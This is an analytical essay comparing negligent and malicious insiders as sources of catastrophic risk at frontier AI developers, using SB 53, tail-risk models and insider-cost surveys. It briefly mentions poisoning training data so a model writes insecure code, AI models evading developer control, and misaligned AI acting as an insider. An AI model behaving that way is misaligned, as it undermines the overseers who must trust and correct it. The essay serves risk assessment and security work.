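# Do negligent or malicious insiders drive the catastrophic risk from internal access to frontier AI?

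## Negligent and malicious insiders, and what counts as catastrophe

An insider is anyone with authorised access to an organisation's systems, information or premises, such as an employee or a contractor. Security specialists usually sort insiders by how the harm comes about. A negligent insider causes harm unintentionally, through a mistake, carelessness or a shortcut around a rule. A malicious insider deliberately misuses access, for example to steal, sabotage or spy. A compromised insider is one whose credentials or account an outsider has taken over. Some insiders at companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) work with systems that could help somebody cause a disaster. People disagree about which kind of insider is most likely to cause one.

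In Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026), a survey of 354 organisations, negligence accounted for 53 per cent of insider incidents, more than malice and stolen credentials combined. California's law on frontier AI sets its monetary threshold for a catastrophe at $1 billion in damage. At the survey's average cost of $747,107, it would take about 1,340 negligent incidents to reach that sum. But a single theft, act of sabotage or mistake could in principle reach it alone, so neither the share of incidents nor their average cost does much to show which kind of insider drives the catastrophic risk.

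### Who counts as an insider, and how intent varies

The standard American definition of insider threat comes from the National Insider Threat Task Force, which guides federal agencies. In 2012 the Task Force defined it as the threat that an insider will use authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm the security of the United States. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later adapted the definition for organisations of any kind in *Insider Threat Mitigation*, keeping the same two adverbs. Both versions therefore cover carelessness. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) rely on this point in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* when they argue that AI models with authorised access count as insiders too.

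Other specialists define insiders much more narrowly. Martin and Mercer's *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) defines an insider as a person who betrays trust by exploiting, or intending to exploit, legitimate access in ways that could cause harm. The British government's authority on personnel security used a similar definition for years, then switched in 2023 to one that covers everyone with access. Under the older wording, someone who leaves a laptop on a train is not an insider, and the negligent share of insider incidents falls to roughly zero by definition. Stolen credentials are also classified inconsistently. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* classifies an employee who unknowingly clicks a malicious link as an accidental insider, while Ponemon has a separate class for attackers who steal a login, commonly by phishing, so the same event can fall into either category.

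Intent itself comes in degrees. Imagine five people at an AI developer:

- An engineer sets the permissions on a storage folder wrongly and leaves a model open to the internet for a weekend.
- A researcher knows that the model must stay on a locked-down cluster but copies it to an ordinary server, because approval takes three days and the deadline is tomorrow.
- A safety tester, convinced that the company is hiding a dangerous capability, hands an unreleased model to an outside academic to prove it.
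- A contractor copies the model and sells it to a foreign intelligence service.
- A programmer with a grudge slips corrupted examples into the training data, so that the next model writes insecure code.

The engineer is clearly negligent, and the contractor and the programmer are clearly malicious. The researcher broke a rule on purpose but meant no harm, which is also negligence. CISA describes negligent insiders as people who know the policies "but choose to ignore them", and puts honest accidents in a separate category. A large negligent class in a survey therefore mixes slips with deliberate rule-breaking. The safety tester is harder to classify, because CISA ties intentional threats to personal benefit or a grievance, and the tester has neither. But the tester deliberately misuses access, and any control meant to stop the contractor has to stop the tester too, so the tester fits better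 in the malicious class, even if the word is harsh.

A negligent insider can cause as much harm as a malicious one, since the engineer's open folder and the contractor's sale can put the same model in the same hands. But the sale is more likely to cause serious harm, because the contractor delivers the model to a buyer who wants to use it, whereas the engineer's slip does serious damage only if somebody hostile looks in that folder that weekend.

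### What internal access gives a person

Internal access means a developer's own staff, contractors or AI agents using or changing its models, including versions that the public never sees. Of the valuable things it exposes, the easiest to carry off are the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies them can run the model. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, add that a thief can then train the safety measures away, and the developer cannot regain control.

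Staff also get the newest models first, including some that are later judged too dangerous to release widely. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch. Anthropic had its Claude Mythos Preview in-house for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026, and then decided against general release because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. Some insiders can also use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safety filters of a public product. Developers have good reasons to keep these versions (Anthropic put one through a virology trial to see how much help it gave), but they also won't refuse an insider who wants to misuse them.

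Internal access can also extend to the systems that produce the models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists "privileged tasks" that include generating training data, evaluating models, doing safety research and maintaining core infrastructure. A person who can alter any of these can alter the next model, and Delaney and colleagues warn that such tampering could compound over time and be hard to detect. A large computing budget also matters because frontier models need a great deal of hardware. A researcher whose job is to run big experiments already has that hardware, so misuse could look like ordinary work.

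Few people have every kind of internal access. Delaney and colleagues want companies to count separately the staff who can query an internal model, those who can fine-tune it and those who can access its weights, because the damage each group could do differs so much.

They sort the possible damage into theft of weights, sabotage of AI research, and direct catastrophic misuse, such as using a model to develop a bioweapon. Weights can also leak by accident, and a careless change to training code can ruin a model just as a malicious one can. But it is hard to see how anybody could build a bioweapon by accident. A mistake can only contribute to that outcome by creating an opportunity for someone else who intends harm.

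### The threshold in SB 53

California enacted SB 53, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. In the text that AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" of a disaster to which a developer contributes in a material way by building, storing, using or deploying a frontier model. The disaster has to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cost more than $1 billion in damaged or lost property. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of these things:

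- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The Act's definition has some odd consequences for insiders. The 1,340 negligent incidents would never add up to a catastrophe, because the threshold applies to a single incident. Stealing a model's weights, however valuable, is not in itself a catastrophe under the Act, because only what the model goes on to do counts. A billion-dollar cyberattack in which an insider steered the model step by step might also fall outside the definition, because a human was overseeing the model. Such an attack would still be a disaster, so only the definition's scale is worth borrowing: more than 50 people killed or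 seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

The Act covers internal use of frontier models, although in-house use does not count as "deploying" a model, which means making it available to a third party. The definition of catastrophic risk includes both "use" and "storage". Large developers, those with revenues above $500 million, must publish how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use and how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their internal-use risk assessments, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. These rules apply whether or not an insider intends harm. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders will not be able to use them to work out which insiders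 are dangerous.

Most insider studies instead measure what an incident costs the firm that suffers it. Ponemon defines an incident by damage to the organisation's own core data, networks or systems, and adds up the firm's spending on investigation, containment and repair along with its downtime and lost revenue. If a contractor got a workable recipe for a pathogen out of an unfiltered internal model, the firm's data, networks and systems would all be intact, and the cost by this method would be zero until somebody noticed. Conversely, a California State Assembly analysis of the bill's late amendments lists an exemption for risks that would result in a loss of equity value, so a developer whose shares collapsed after a leak could lose billions without that loss counting towards the threshold.

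### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about insiders often slide between asking which class causes the most incidents, which causes the most total loss, and which is likeliest to cause a catastrophe. The answers can all differ. Here is an invented developer's record over ten years, with any catastrophe left out of the loss columns:

| Class of insider | Incidents | Average loss | Total loss | Chance that one incident turns catastrophic | Chance of a catastrophe in the decade |
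| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negligent | 1,000 | $0.2 million | $200 million | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 0.1% |
| Malicious | 20 | $5 million | $100 million | 1 in 1,000 | about 2% |
| Compromised | 100 | $3 million | $300 million | 1 in 10,000 | about 1% |

Negligent insiders cause the most incidents, compromised insiders the highest financial costs, and malicious insiders the most catastrophic risk. But the ranking for catastrophe depends on a guess that a careless incident turns catastrophic once in a million times. If the rate is once in 20,000, negligent insiders lead on catastrophe as well, at about 5 per cent. This rate can't be estimated from a count of ordinary incidents, because those are by definition the ones that did not turn into disasters.

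If negligent incidents are N times as common as malicious ones, malicious insiders are the more likely source of catastrophe when a malicious incident is more than N times as dangerous as a negligent one. In Ponemon's data, 53 per cent of incidents are negligent and 27 per cent malicious, so N is only about two. An AI developer may have a very different mix. With fifty slips for every theft, as in the table, a theft would have to be more than fifty times as dangerous as a slip. That may well be true, but it needs an argument.

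### Why trusted staff may not make internal use safe

Whether negligent or malicious insiders drive catastrophic risk matters because of a common argument about internal use. The argument is that a public model needs filters and monitoring because some members of the public would like to build weapons. A company's staff are few, have been screened and can be dismissed, and hardly any of them want to hurt anyone. On this reasoning, a model that would be dangerous if released publicly is safe enough to use internally.

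Delaney and colleagues accept thorough vetting, a low number of flagged individuals and strong deterrence as evidence that insider risk is low. They class this evidence under motive, which they consider alongside means and opportunity. Evidence about motive is of limited use if careless insiders drive the catastrophic risk. Screening out spies and fanatics would then barely reduce that risk, because an engineer who carelessly leaves a folder open would pass any background check. Delaney and colleagues do ask companies to report breaches of security rules "whether or not malicious intent was established", but their account of insider threats is otherwise about people who misuse, steal or maliciously modify models.

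If malicious insiders drive the risk, vetting at least targets the right people, and the question is how well it works on the most dangerous of them. Martin and Mercer think the insiders with the greatest potential for harm are those whom a hostile state or a criminal group recruits and directs. Delaney and colleagues think even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate that risk, and that foreign agents are especially hard to catch. Technical defences are also weak against these insiders. In May 2025 Anthropic changed its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to exclude both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from its ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections for its more dangerous models. A developer relies on trust to protect against such people more than the phrase "trusted staff" suggests.

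Some objections hold whether negligent or malicious insiders pose the greater risk. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, raises the possibility that employees could misuse a model for ideological or practical reasons. It also doubts that society wants a few individuals deciding in secret how to use very powerful systems. A former OpenAI researcher argues in *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* that companies should monitor internal use "even if they fully trust their employees", because the model itself may misbehave. Developers also expect mistakes from good staff, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions new controls to stop employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker protections than intended.

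The trusted circle can also extend well beyond staff. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people used Anthropic's models through its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026 while the filters against biological weapons were not working there. Outside vendors had vetted these people, and Anthropic wrote that a would-be attacker could probably have got hired at one of the vendors. Its review of the transcripts found no clearly concerning misuse. The filter failure was caused by a mistake with a software setting meant only for internal use. A catastrophe would still have required someone among the 50,000 who wanted to cause one, so it could reasonably have been classed as either negligent or malicious.

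## How rare severe events can outweigh frequent small ones

To weigh many small losses against a few very large ones, insurers and banks usually estimate the frequency of each kind of incident (how many happen in a year) separately from its severity (how much harm one does). The same method suits insiders. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts from it to think about catastrophes from frontier AI. In this approach, incidents arrive at random at some average yearly rate, which statisticians call a Poisson process, and each incident's loss is drawn from a probability distribution. With a rate and a loss distribution for each class of insider, one can calculate how large a loss has to be before one class overtakes another as its more likely cause.

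### Ten errors and one malicious act a year

Whether rare severe events outweigh frequent small ones depends mostly on how losses are distributed. Some quantities, such as human height, stay close to their average. Newman notes in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that the tallest man on record was less than five times the height of the shortest. By contrast, Böcker and Klüppelberg, in *Multivariate Models for Operational Risk*, treat bank losses from failed processes, people and systems as heavy-tailed, meaning that very large losses are rare but still frequent enough to make up much of the total.

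The usual heavy-tailed choice is the Pareto distribution. Take a floor u, the smallest loss worth counting. The chance that an incident costs more than x is then (u/x)^α, where α is the tail exponent. With α = 2, losses above ten times a given size are a hundred times rarer than losses above that size. With α = 1.5 they are only about 32 times rarer, so a lower exponent means more extreme losses. If a class of insider causes λ incidents a year, incidents costing more than x happen at a yearly rate of

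λ(u/x)^α

Now imagine a developer whose staff make 10 costly errors a year, with a tail exponent of 2, and commit one malicious act a year, with an exponent of 1.5 and the same floor. The average Pareto loss is αu/(α − 1), which comes to 2u for an error and 3u for a malicious act. Errors therefore cost 20u a year and malice 3u, so errors account for 87 per cent of the average yearly loss. The picture changes with the size of the loss:

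| Loss greater than | Errors | Malicious acts | Malicious acts per error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| u | 10 a year | 1 a year | 0.1 |
| 10u | once in 10 years | once in 32 years | 0.3 |
| 100u | once in 1,000 years | once in 1,000 years | 1 |
| 1,000u | once in 100,000 years | once in 32,000 years | 3 |
| 10,000u | once in 10 million years | once in 1 million years | 10 |

If u is $100,000, the two classes are equally likely to cause a loss above $10 million, and malice is ten times likelier to cause one above $1 billion, the threshold in SB 53. (The rates in the bottom rows are tiny because the invented numbers suit ordinary business losses. The ratio is the part to look at.)

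Malice would be the more likely source of a billion-dollar loss, but the developer would see little sign of this in its own files. The median error costs 1.4u and the median malicious act 1.6u, so ordinary incidents of the two kinds look similar. In ten years the developer would see about 100 errors, the worst costing around 10u, and about 10 malicious acts, the worst costing around 5u. A manager reading the files would correctly conclude that errors were more frequent, cost more in total and caused the worst single incident.

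Averages are also unreliable here. Newman shows that a power law with a tail exponent of 2 or less has no finite variance, and one with an exponent of 1 or less has no finite mean. (Newman's own exponents are larger by one because they describe the density of the distribution.) The intensity of wars between 1816 and 1980 has an exponent of about 0.8 on the scale used here. The average of one batch of such data may be very different from the average of the next.

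### Where the two classes cross

The loss at which malice overtakes errors follows from setting the two rates equal. With subscripts e for errors and m for malice:

λe(u/x)^αe = λm(u/x)^αm

Dividing and rearranging gives (x/u)^(αe − αm) = λe/λm, and so the crossover is

x* = u(λe/λm)^(1/(αe − αm))

In the example, the crossover is at 10^(1/0.5) = 100 times the floor. With fifty errors for every malicious act instead of ten, it moves to 2,500u, or $250 million, still well short of the threshold in SB 53. The exponents matter far more. If the ratio stays at ten but malice has an exponent of 1.8 instead of 1.5, the crossover rises to 100,000u, or $10 billion, and errors are the likelier cause of a billion-dollar loss. At 1.9 it reaches a quadrillion dollars, several times the yearly output of the world economy, so in practice malice never becomes the likelier cause.

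This is a problem because exponents are hard to measure. By Newman's formula, the standard error is roughly the exponent divided by the square root of the number of incidents. With ten malicious acts and a true exponent of 1.5, the standard error would be about 0.5, too large to distinguish 1.5 from 2. Reducing it to 0.1 would take 225 malicious acts, or 225 years of the imaginary developer's files. To measure exponents at all, researchers have to pool records from many firms, including some very different from an AI developer.

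If both classes have the same exponent and the same floor, errors are ten times likelier than malicious acts at every size, and the survey count would be a good guide to catastrophic risk. Malice could still lead if its floor were higher. With an exponent of 1.5 for both classes and a floor of 10u for malice, malicious acts would be about three times likelier than errors to exceed any size above that floor. If the floors are equal and errors have the heavier tail as well as the higher frequency, errors are likelier than malicious acts at every size.

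When the exponents differ, Böcker and Klüppelberg prove that the class with the heaviest tail dominates the extreme end of the total loss, however the classes depend on one another. An extreme total then most likely comes from one huge loss in that class rather than many smaller ones. However, the proof holds in the limit of ever larger losses, and the crossover formula shows that the heaviest tail may start to dominate only at losses too large to happen. *Estimating Operational Risk Capital with Greater Accuracy, Precision, and Robustness* (2014) notes that the amount of money banks set aside for such losses depends far more on severity than on frequency. In the example, the loss that errors exceed with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 is 100u. Doubling the number of errors raises it to 141u, while lowering their exponent from 2 to 1.5 raises it to 464u.

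Real harm also has a ceiling. Newman points out that some distributions follow a power law for part of their range and then fall off sharply. Suppose any incident at the developer that would have exceeded some maximum harm M does M instead. The tails beyond M then don't matter, only how often each class reaches M. If M is 50u, errors reach it once in 250 years and malicious acts once in about 350. If M is 10,000u, malicious acts reach it ten times as often as errors. Errors are therefore more likely to be the main danger when the ceiling is low. Exposure of model weights may have a low ceiling, since one open folder can expose as much as any thief could take.

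### Why malice may have the heavier tail

The comparison depends heavily on the exponents. The main reason to expect them to differ is that a thief or saboteur can look for the place where the same effort does the most harm, whereas an error happens wherever somebody was working.

*Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared the damage from random failures in a network with the damage from an attacker who picks the most connected nodes. It measured damage by the network's diameter, defined as the average length of the shortest path between two nodes. One simulation used a "scale-free" network of 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links, in which a few hubs have a great many links and most nodes have one or two. Removing 5 per cent of the nodes at random left the diameter unchanged, while removing the 5 per cent with the most links doubled it. On a map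 of the Internet, randomly removing 2.5 per cent of nodes had no effect, though that is nearly ten times the normal failure rate of routers. Removing the best-connected 2.5 per cent more than tripled the diameter, and at about 3 per cent the network broke apart.

In the same test on networks with evenly spread links, it made almost no difference whether nodes were removed by chance or by an attacker. So choosing targets helps an attacker only when some are much worse to lose than others. This is true at an AI developer, where the best model's weights matter far more than most files. But the analogy overstates the advantage of malicious insiders in two ways. The simulated attacker had a complete map of the network, which few insiders have. Errors at a company also aren't random, because engineers spend much of their time on the most important systems and so make many of their mistakes there.

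Concealment is another reason. Suppose the harm from an incident starts at u and grows exponentially at rate g until somebody discovers it, which happens at random at a constant rate d. The chance that the incident is still undiscovered after a time t is e^(−dt). The harm reaches x when t = ln(x/u)/g, so the chance of exceeding x is (u/x)^(d/g), which is a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of d/g. An insider who cuts the rate of discovery by a quarter, perhaps by deleting logs, lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.5, the same gap as in the example above. Persistence also makes severe harm more likely, because a saboteur who sees a change reversed can try again, whereas an engineer who learns of a slip will usually fix it.

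This argument covers only harms that grow while nobody notices, such as tampered training data that shapes one model after another. It also assumes that people find errors quickly, but even a wrong setting that nobody is hiding may go unnoticed if nobody is looking for it.

Malicious insiders also react to defences, which makes any estimate for malice less reliable than one for errors. Security agencies often score a danger by multiplying the threat (the chance that somebody attacks), the vulnerability (the chance that the attack succeeds) and the consequence (the harm if it does). The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox objected in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (2008) that this formula ignores correlations among the three numbers, and that estimating an intelligent opponent's actions directly can give ambiguous or mistaken results. Suppose an alarm is off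 one night in ten and a thief strikes one night in a hundred. Multiplying gives a successful theft one night in a thousand. But an insider who knows the alarm schedule will strike only when the alarm is off, so the true figure is one night in a hundred.

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) works through a case in which an attacker's advance knowledge changes the best defence. The attacker can choose plan A, with a 30 per cent chance of success, or plan B, with 60 per cent, and either would kill a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, cutting its deaths to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000. Because plan B is more likely to succeed, the defender protects heavily against it and expects to save 540,000 lives. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether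 B will work, and switches to A in the four cases out of ten when it won't. Light protection against both plans then saves more, an expected 576,000 lives. An insider is unusually well placed to find this out, because staff can learn during ordinary work which alarms nobody answers.

Past data can mislead for the same reason. In another of Brown and Cox's invented cases, attacks of type B were about twice as easy as attacks of type A for experts and amateurs alike. But A had succeeded 46 per cent of the time and B only 11 per cent, because experts had mostly used A and amateurs had mostly used B. A defender who relied on those overall rates would strengthen A and push everyone towards the easier attack. A record of insider cases that mixes petty fraudsters with foreign agents could mislead a developer in the same way.

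Brown and Cox were answering analysts who saw no fundamental difference between judging the probability of an attack and judging that of a natural or engineering failure, and who defended expected harm as a useful first indicator. Those analysts have a point, since a developer has to divide its security budget somehow. Brown and Cox propose instead considering a range of probabilities and choosing the defence that does best in the worst case. For the model here, that means treating the frequency and exponent for malice as ranges that shift when the defences change. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) reach a compatible result for budgets in *Nature plays with dice*. They find that the best policy against chance is to concentrate money where it has the most impact, while the best policy against an adversary is to spread it to reduce the damage possible at the most vulnerable sites.

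### Why errors may have the heavier tail

An insider's ability to choose the worst target matters only if the insider wants the worst outcome, and most malicious insiders seem to want something more ordinary. The Insider Threat Study, which covered financial firms between 1996 and 2002, found that greed was the most common motive, according to CU Times' *Greed most common reason for insider crimes in financial services* (2004). In one case, two credit union employees altered credit reports for money, causing more than $215,000 in fraud losses. According to Varonis' *Inside the World of Insider Threats, Part I*, Carnegie Mellon University researchers sorted insider cases that went to trial into theft for financial gain, theft for business advantage (such as taking designs to a new employer), sabotage of computer systems, and a miscellaneous group.

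In *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019), Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute counted only 51 disgruntled insiders among about 1,100 malicious ones (4.6 per cent), but two-thirds of those 51 committed sabotage. People who steal for money or a better job have reasons to limit the damage, because they want to sell something, keep their own lives intact and avoid the attention that a disaster would bring.

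The evidence on the most dangerous cases has gaps. The institute's figures come from American cases of fraud, sabotage, theft of intellectual property and misuse, mostly in federal criminal courts, with no category for espionage. PERSEREC, the US Defense Department's research centre on personnel security, found that among Americans who spied, money had declined as a primary motive since 1990 while divided loyalties had become more important. Outsiders had recruited or induced 14 per cent of the insiders in the institute's cases. A greedy insider can contribute to a catastrophe without wanting one, by selling to somebody with worse aims.

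Deterrence also affects the two classes differently. Brown and Cox observe that it plays no role in risk assessment for safety systems but is important in security. The prospect of prison can stop a thief, but it does little to prevent slips, because nobody decides to make one. It can also deter a researcher who would knowingly break a rule to meet a deadline. In the example, deterrence that stopped nine malicious acts in ten would move the crossover from 100u to 10,000u, and the two classes would be equally likely to cause a billion-dollar loss. But that assumes deterrence works equally well on every kind of malicious insider. If it stops petty thieves but not committed agents, the number of malicious acts falls while the risk of catastrophe barely changes.

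Automation may do the most to raise the chance of catastrophic errors. The physicists' simulation of random failure removed nodes independently, one after another, but a faulty software update can hit every machine that installs it on the same morning, as has happened in some well-known accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives a hypothetical example of a catastrophic accident in which a company's AI coding agent introduces a bug into a core technology platform and causes widespread system shutdowns. The error reaches a hub without anyone choosing a target, because the software is already installed there. Brown and Cox's benchmark for a serious attack on the power grid is the 2003 blackout in the American Northeast, which was an accident.

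*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that AI incidents per unit of use seem to be falling while the largest single losses rise, so rare severe events could come to dominate the expected loss. Its examples are a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot made up in 2022, and a 2025 lawsuit over false claims by Google's AI search feature that cost a Minnesota solar company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Two examples are weak evidence of a trend, and neither involves an insider, but both harms came from mistakes. Malicious insiders can also use automation, for instance by slipping a bad change into an update. Automation therefore increases the severe losses that both negligent and malicious insiders can cause. It may also narrow the gap between them, since a careless person can now cause harm on a scale that once took planning.

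### Disasters that need both

So far each incident has had one cause, but many disasters need two, as when an engineer leaves a folder open and a spy looks inside it. Suppose that of ten disasters, three needed only an error, two needed only malice, and five needed both. Preventing all errors would have stopped eight, and preventing all malice would have stopped seven. Preventing both would have stopped ten, not fifteen, because the five that needed both are included in each count.

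A question like "what share of catastrophes do negligent insiders cause?" may therefore have no single answer, because errors can be responsible for 80 per cent of them and malice for 70 per cent. A database that files each disaster under one heading must assign the five mixed cases to either error or malice. If all five go under error, the split between error and malice is eight to two, and if all five go under malice, it is three to seven. A survey's coding rules could therefore determine which cause appears more common.

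In a mixed case, the malicious person may be an outsider. Suppose insiders committed the two disasters that needed only malice, and outsiders exploited an employee's slip in three of the five mixed ones. Insider negligence was then necessary in eight disasters and insider malice in four. If all five attackers in the mixed cases were insiders, the figures would be eight and seven. Anyone who argues that carelessness is the main danger should therefore say whether they are counting cases with outside attackers.

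A bioweapon attack requires someone who intends it, so probably none would result from error alone. Preventing the mistakes that attackers could exploit may still be the best way to prevent such an attack, if mistakes are easier to stop than attackers.

### What a clean record allows

A developer that has never had a catastrophe caused by an insider, careless or malicious, can take more reassurance from a long record than from a short one. If catastrophes happen at a yearly rate r, the chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−rn). Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives r = 3.0/n, which doctors know as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule when a colleague reports no complications, because zero events in n patients still allows a risk of up to 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence.

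Suppose five developers have each run for five years without a catastrophe, which makes 25 developer-years. If the rate were about 12 per cent a year, a record this clean would still occur about one time in twenty, so the record can't rule out a rate that high, though it doesn't make one likely. (The 12 per cent is three divided by the number of years, a rule Eypasch and colleagues give for more than 30 cases. The exact limit for 25 separate yearly trials is 11.3 per cent.) The record also does little to distinguish between lower rates, because the chance of 25 clean years is 78 per cent at a rate of 1 per cent a year and 98 per cent at 0.1 per cent. By the same one-in-twenty standard, ruling out a rate of 1 per cent takes about 300 clean years, and ruling out 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000.

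A clean record can't show which class of insider is more dangerous, because the limit is 12 per cent for both negligent and malicious insiders. Adding the two limits gives 24 per cent, although the same record limits all catastrophes together to 12 per cent. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule because its pessimism compounds when an analyst combines several such limits.

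Counting all 25 developer-years may also make the record look safer than it is. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a medical trial that reports "no events" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked and how long they followed the patients. At an AI developer, a stolen copy of the weights might go unnoticed for years. The early years may also be weak evidence, because the models of that time could not have helped anybody cause a catastrophe. If only five of the 25 developer-years involved models that could, the limit rises from 12 per cent a year to 60 per cent.

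Zeros carry so little information that analysts have to bring in other knowledge. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends openly combining the data with everything else the analyst knows, because a deliberately cautious upper limit can backfire when someone later bases a decision on it. Insiders in banks, laboratories and armed forces are one place to look for such knowledge. Carpenter and colleagues warn against relying on the past alone, a habit they call the Lucretius problem. They suggest that one group write detailed stories of possible catastrophes while insurance underwriters independently estimate the probability and cost of each.

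The US government already asks insurers for something similar. In a 2024 exercise, it had them estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spread radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta. Applied to insiders, this method might give too much weight to malice. A plot to steal a model is easier to imagine in advance than a chain of small mistakes that ends in disaster, so errors may cause a disproportionate share of the catastrophes that nobody has thought of.

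## Industry surveys of what insider incidents cost

Much of the case that carelessness is the main insider danger rests on surveys of what incidents cost companies. A widely quoted one is the Ponemon Institute study from the first section, which has had seven editions since 2016. DTEX, which sells insider-risk software, paid for the 2026 edition. Ponemon's researchers interviewed 8,750 IT and security staff at 354 organisations, all of which had suffered at least one material insider incident. Multiplying the number of incidents by the cost of each gives the yearly costs:

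| Class | Incidents per organisation per year | Cost per incident | Yearly cost | Share of yearly cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negligent | 13.8 | $747,107 | $10.3 million | 53% |
| Malicious | 6.3 | $742,125 | $4.7 million | 24% |
| Credential theft | 5.3 | $842,462 | $4.5 million | 23% |
| All | 25.4 | about $766,000 | $19.5 million | 100% |

Negligent incidents account for the largest share of these organisations' total cost because they are more than twice as common as malicious ones. A negligent incident cost only $4,982 more than a malicious one, a difference of less than 1 per cent.

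The negligent share also depends on how credential theft is classified, since the thief is usually an outsider. If credential theft is excluded, negligence accounts for 69 per cent of both incidents and cost. If it is counted as negligence, because an employee fell for a phishing message, the share rises to about 75 per cent.

In *Lessons Learned from the 2026 Global Cost of Insider Risks*, the institute's founder, Larry Ponemon (2026), advises organisations to put negligent insiders first because they cause most incidents, and separately to get better at detecting malicious ones, who are harder to catch. He doesn't claim that negligence causes the worst incidents. The security staff interviewed for Ponemon Institute's *2022 Cost of Insider Threats Global Report* (2022) didn't seem to think so either. Of these, 55 per cent were most concerned about credential theft, 24 per cent about malicious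 insiders and 21 per cent about careless ones.

### How the cost per incident has changed

In earlier editions a malicious incident cost much more than a negligent one. These are the costs per incident, in thousands of dollars:

| Edition | Negligent | Malicious | Credential theft | Malicious cost divided by negligent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 210 | 350 | 493 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 278 | 614 | 672 | 2.2 |
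| 2020 | 307 | 756 | 872 | 2.5 |
| 2022 | 485 | 648 | 805 | 1.3 |
| 2023 | about 514 | 702 | 680 | 1.4 |
| 2026 | 747 | 742 | 842 | 1.0 |

(The negligent figure for 2023 is the yearly cost of $7.2 million in Ponemon Institute's *Cost Of Insider Risks Global Report* (2023) divided by 14 incidents.)

Negligent incidents were the cheapest class in every edition in the table before 2026, when they cost slightly more than malicious ones. Credential theft was the most expensive in every edition shown except 2023. Ponemon Institute's *Cost of Insider Threats* (2020) reported that a malicious incident cost two and a half times as much as a negligent one.

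The number of careless incidents barely changed, from 13.2 per organisation in the 2018 edition to 13.8 in 2026. Over the same period, the cost of each one rose 2.7 times, while that of a malicious incident rose by about a fifth. DTEX (2026) links the rise to "shadow AI", meaning staff putting company data into AI tools their employer hasn't approved. That may be right, but Ponemon had asked DTEX's investigators to examine the link between negligence and AI use, so the survey's sponsor supplied part of the explanation.

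The gap between the classes can also depend on a single entry. In the 2022 edition, a malicious incident cost $163,131 more than a negligent one, and $147,025 of that came from remediation, the work of repairing systems afterwards. Remediation cost $159,636 for a malicious incident and $12,611 for a negligent one. The other six activities cost nearly the same for both, so without remediation the two classes would have been close to level already in 2022. The $12,611 figure is odd because the same entry was $67,036 two years earlier, and most of the other costs of negligence had gone up. The drop could be real or a mistake.

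### Figures that don't match

Several of Ponemon's numbers disagree with each other:

- The institute's summary of the 2026 study gives "the average cost per malicious or criminal incidents" as $4.7 million. That is the yearly cost of all 6.3 incidents. A reader who compares it with $747,107 for a negligent incident will conclude that malice is six times as costly.
- Ponemon Institute's *The Security Risk Organizations Should Not Ignore* (2025) makes the same slip, with $3.7 million for a malicious incident and $4.8 million for credential theft. It probably also swaps the two. According to the 2026 summary, organisations had 4.8 credential thefts in 2024 at $779,707 each, which makes $3.7 million.
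- The 2026 study covers 7,490 incidents at 354 organisations, or about 21 each. The table above has 25.4 each, which would make about 9,000 incidents.
- In the 2022 edition, 1,247 credential thefts at 278 organisations come to 4.5 each, but Ponemon gives 5.7 and reports that such thefts had almost doubled from 3.2. At 4.5, the rise was 40 per cent.
- The 2020 edition puts the average cost of an incident at $644,852. This is the plain average of the three classes, as if each were equally common. Weighted by the number of incidents, the average is about $490,000.

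Infosecurity Magazine's *Cost of Insider Incidents Surges 20% to Nearly $20m* wrongly attributes 27 per cent of the money lost in 2025 to malicious incidents. That figure is their share of incidents. Their share of the money lost is 24 per cent, or $4.7 million of $19.5 million. Tarre (2026), in *Insider risk costs soar as AI reshapes workplace data*, got this right, as did Help Net Security's *The $19.5 million insider risk problem*, which describes the $4.7 million as a yearly cost.

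Negligent incidents are the most common by a wide margin in every edition, and none of these errors changes that. But the errors are much larger than the $4,982 difference in cost between a negligent and a malicious incident in 2026, so I would treat the two costs as equal.

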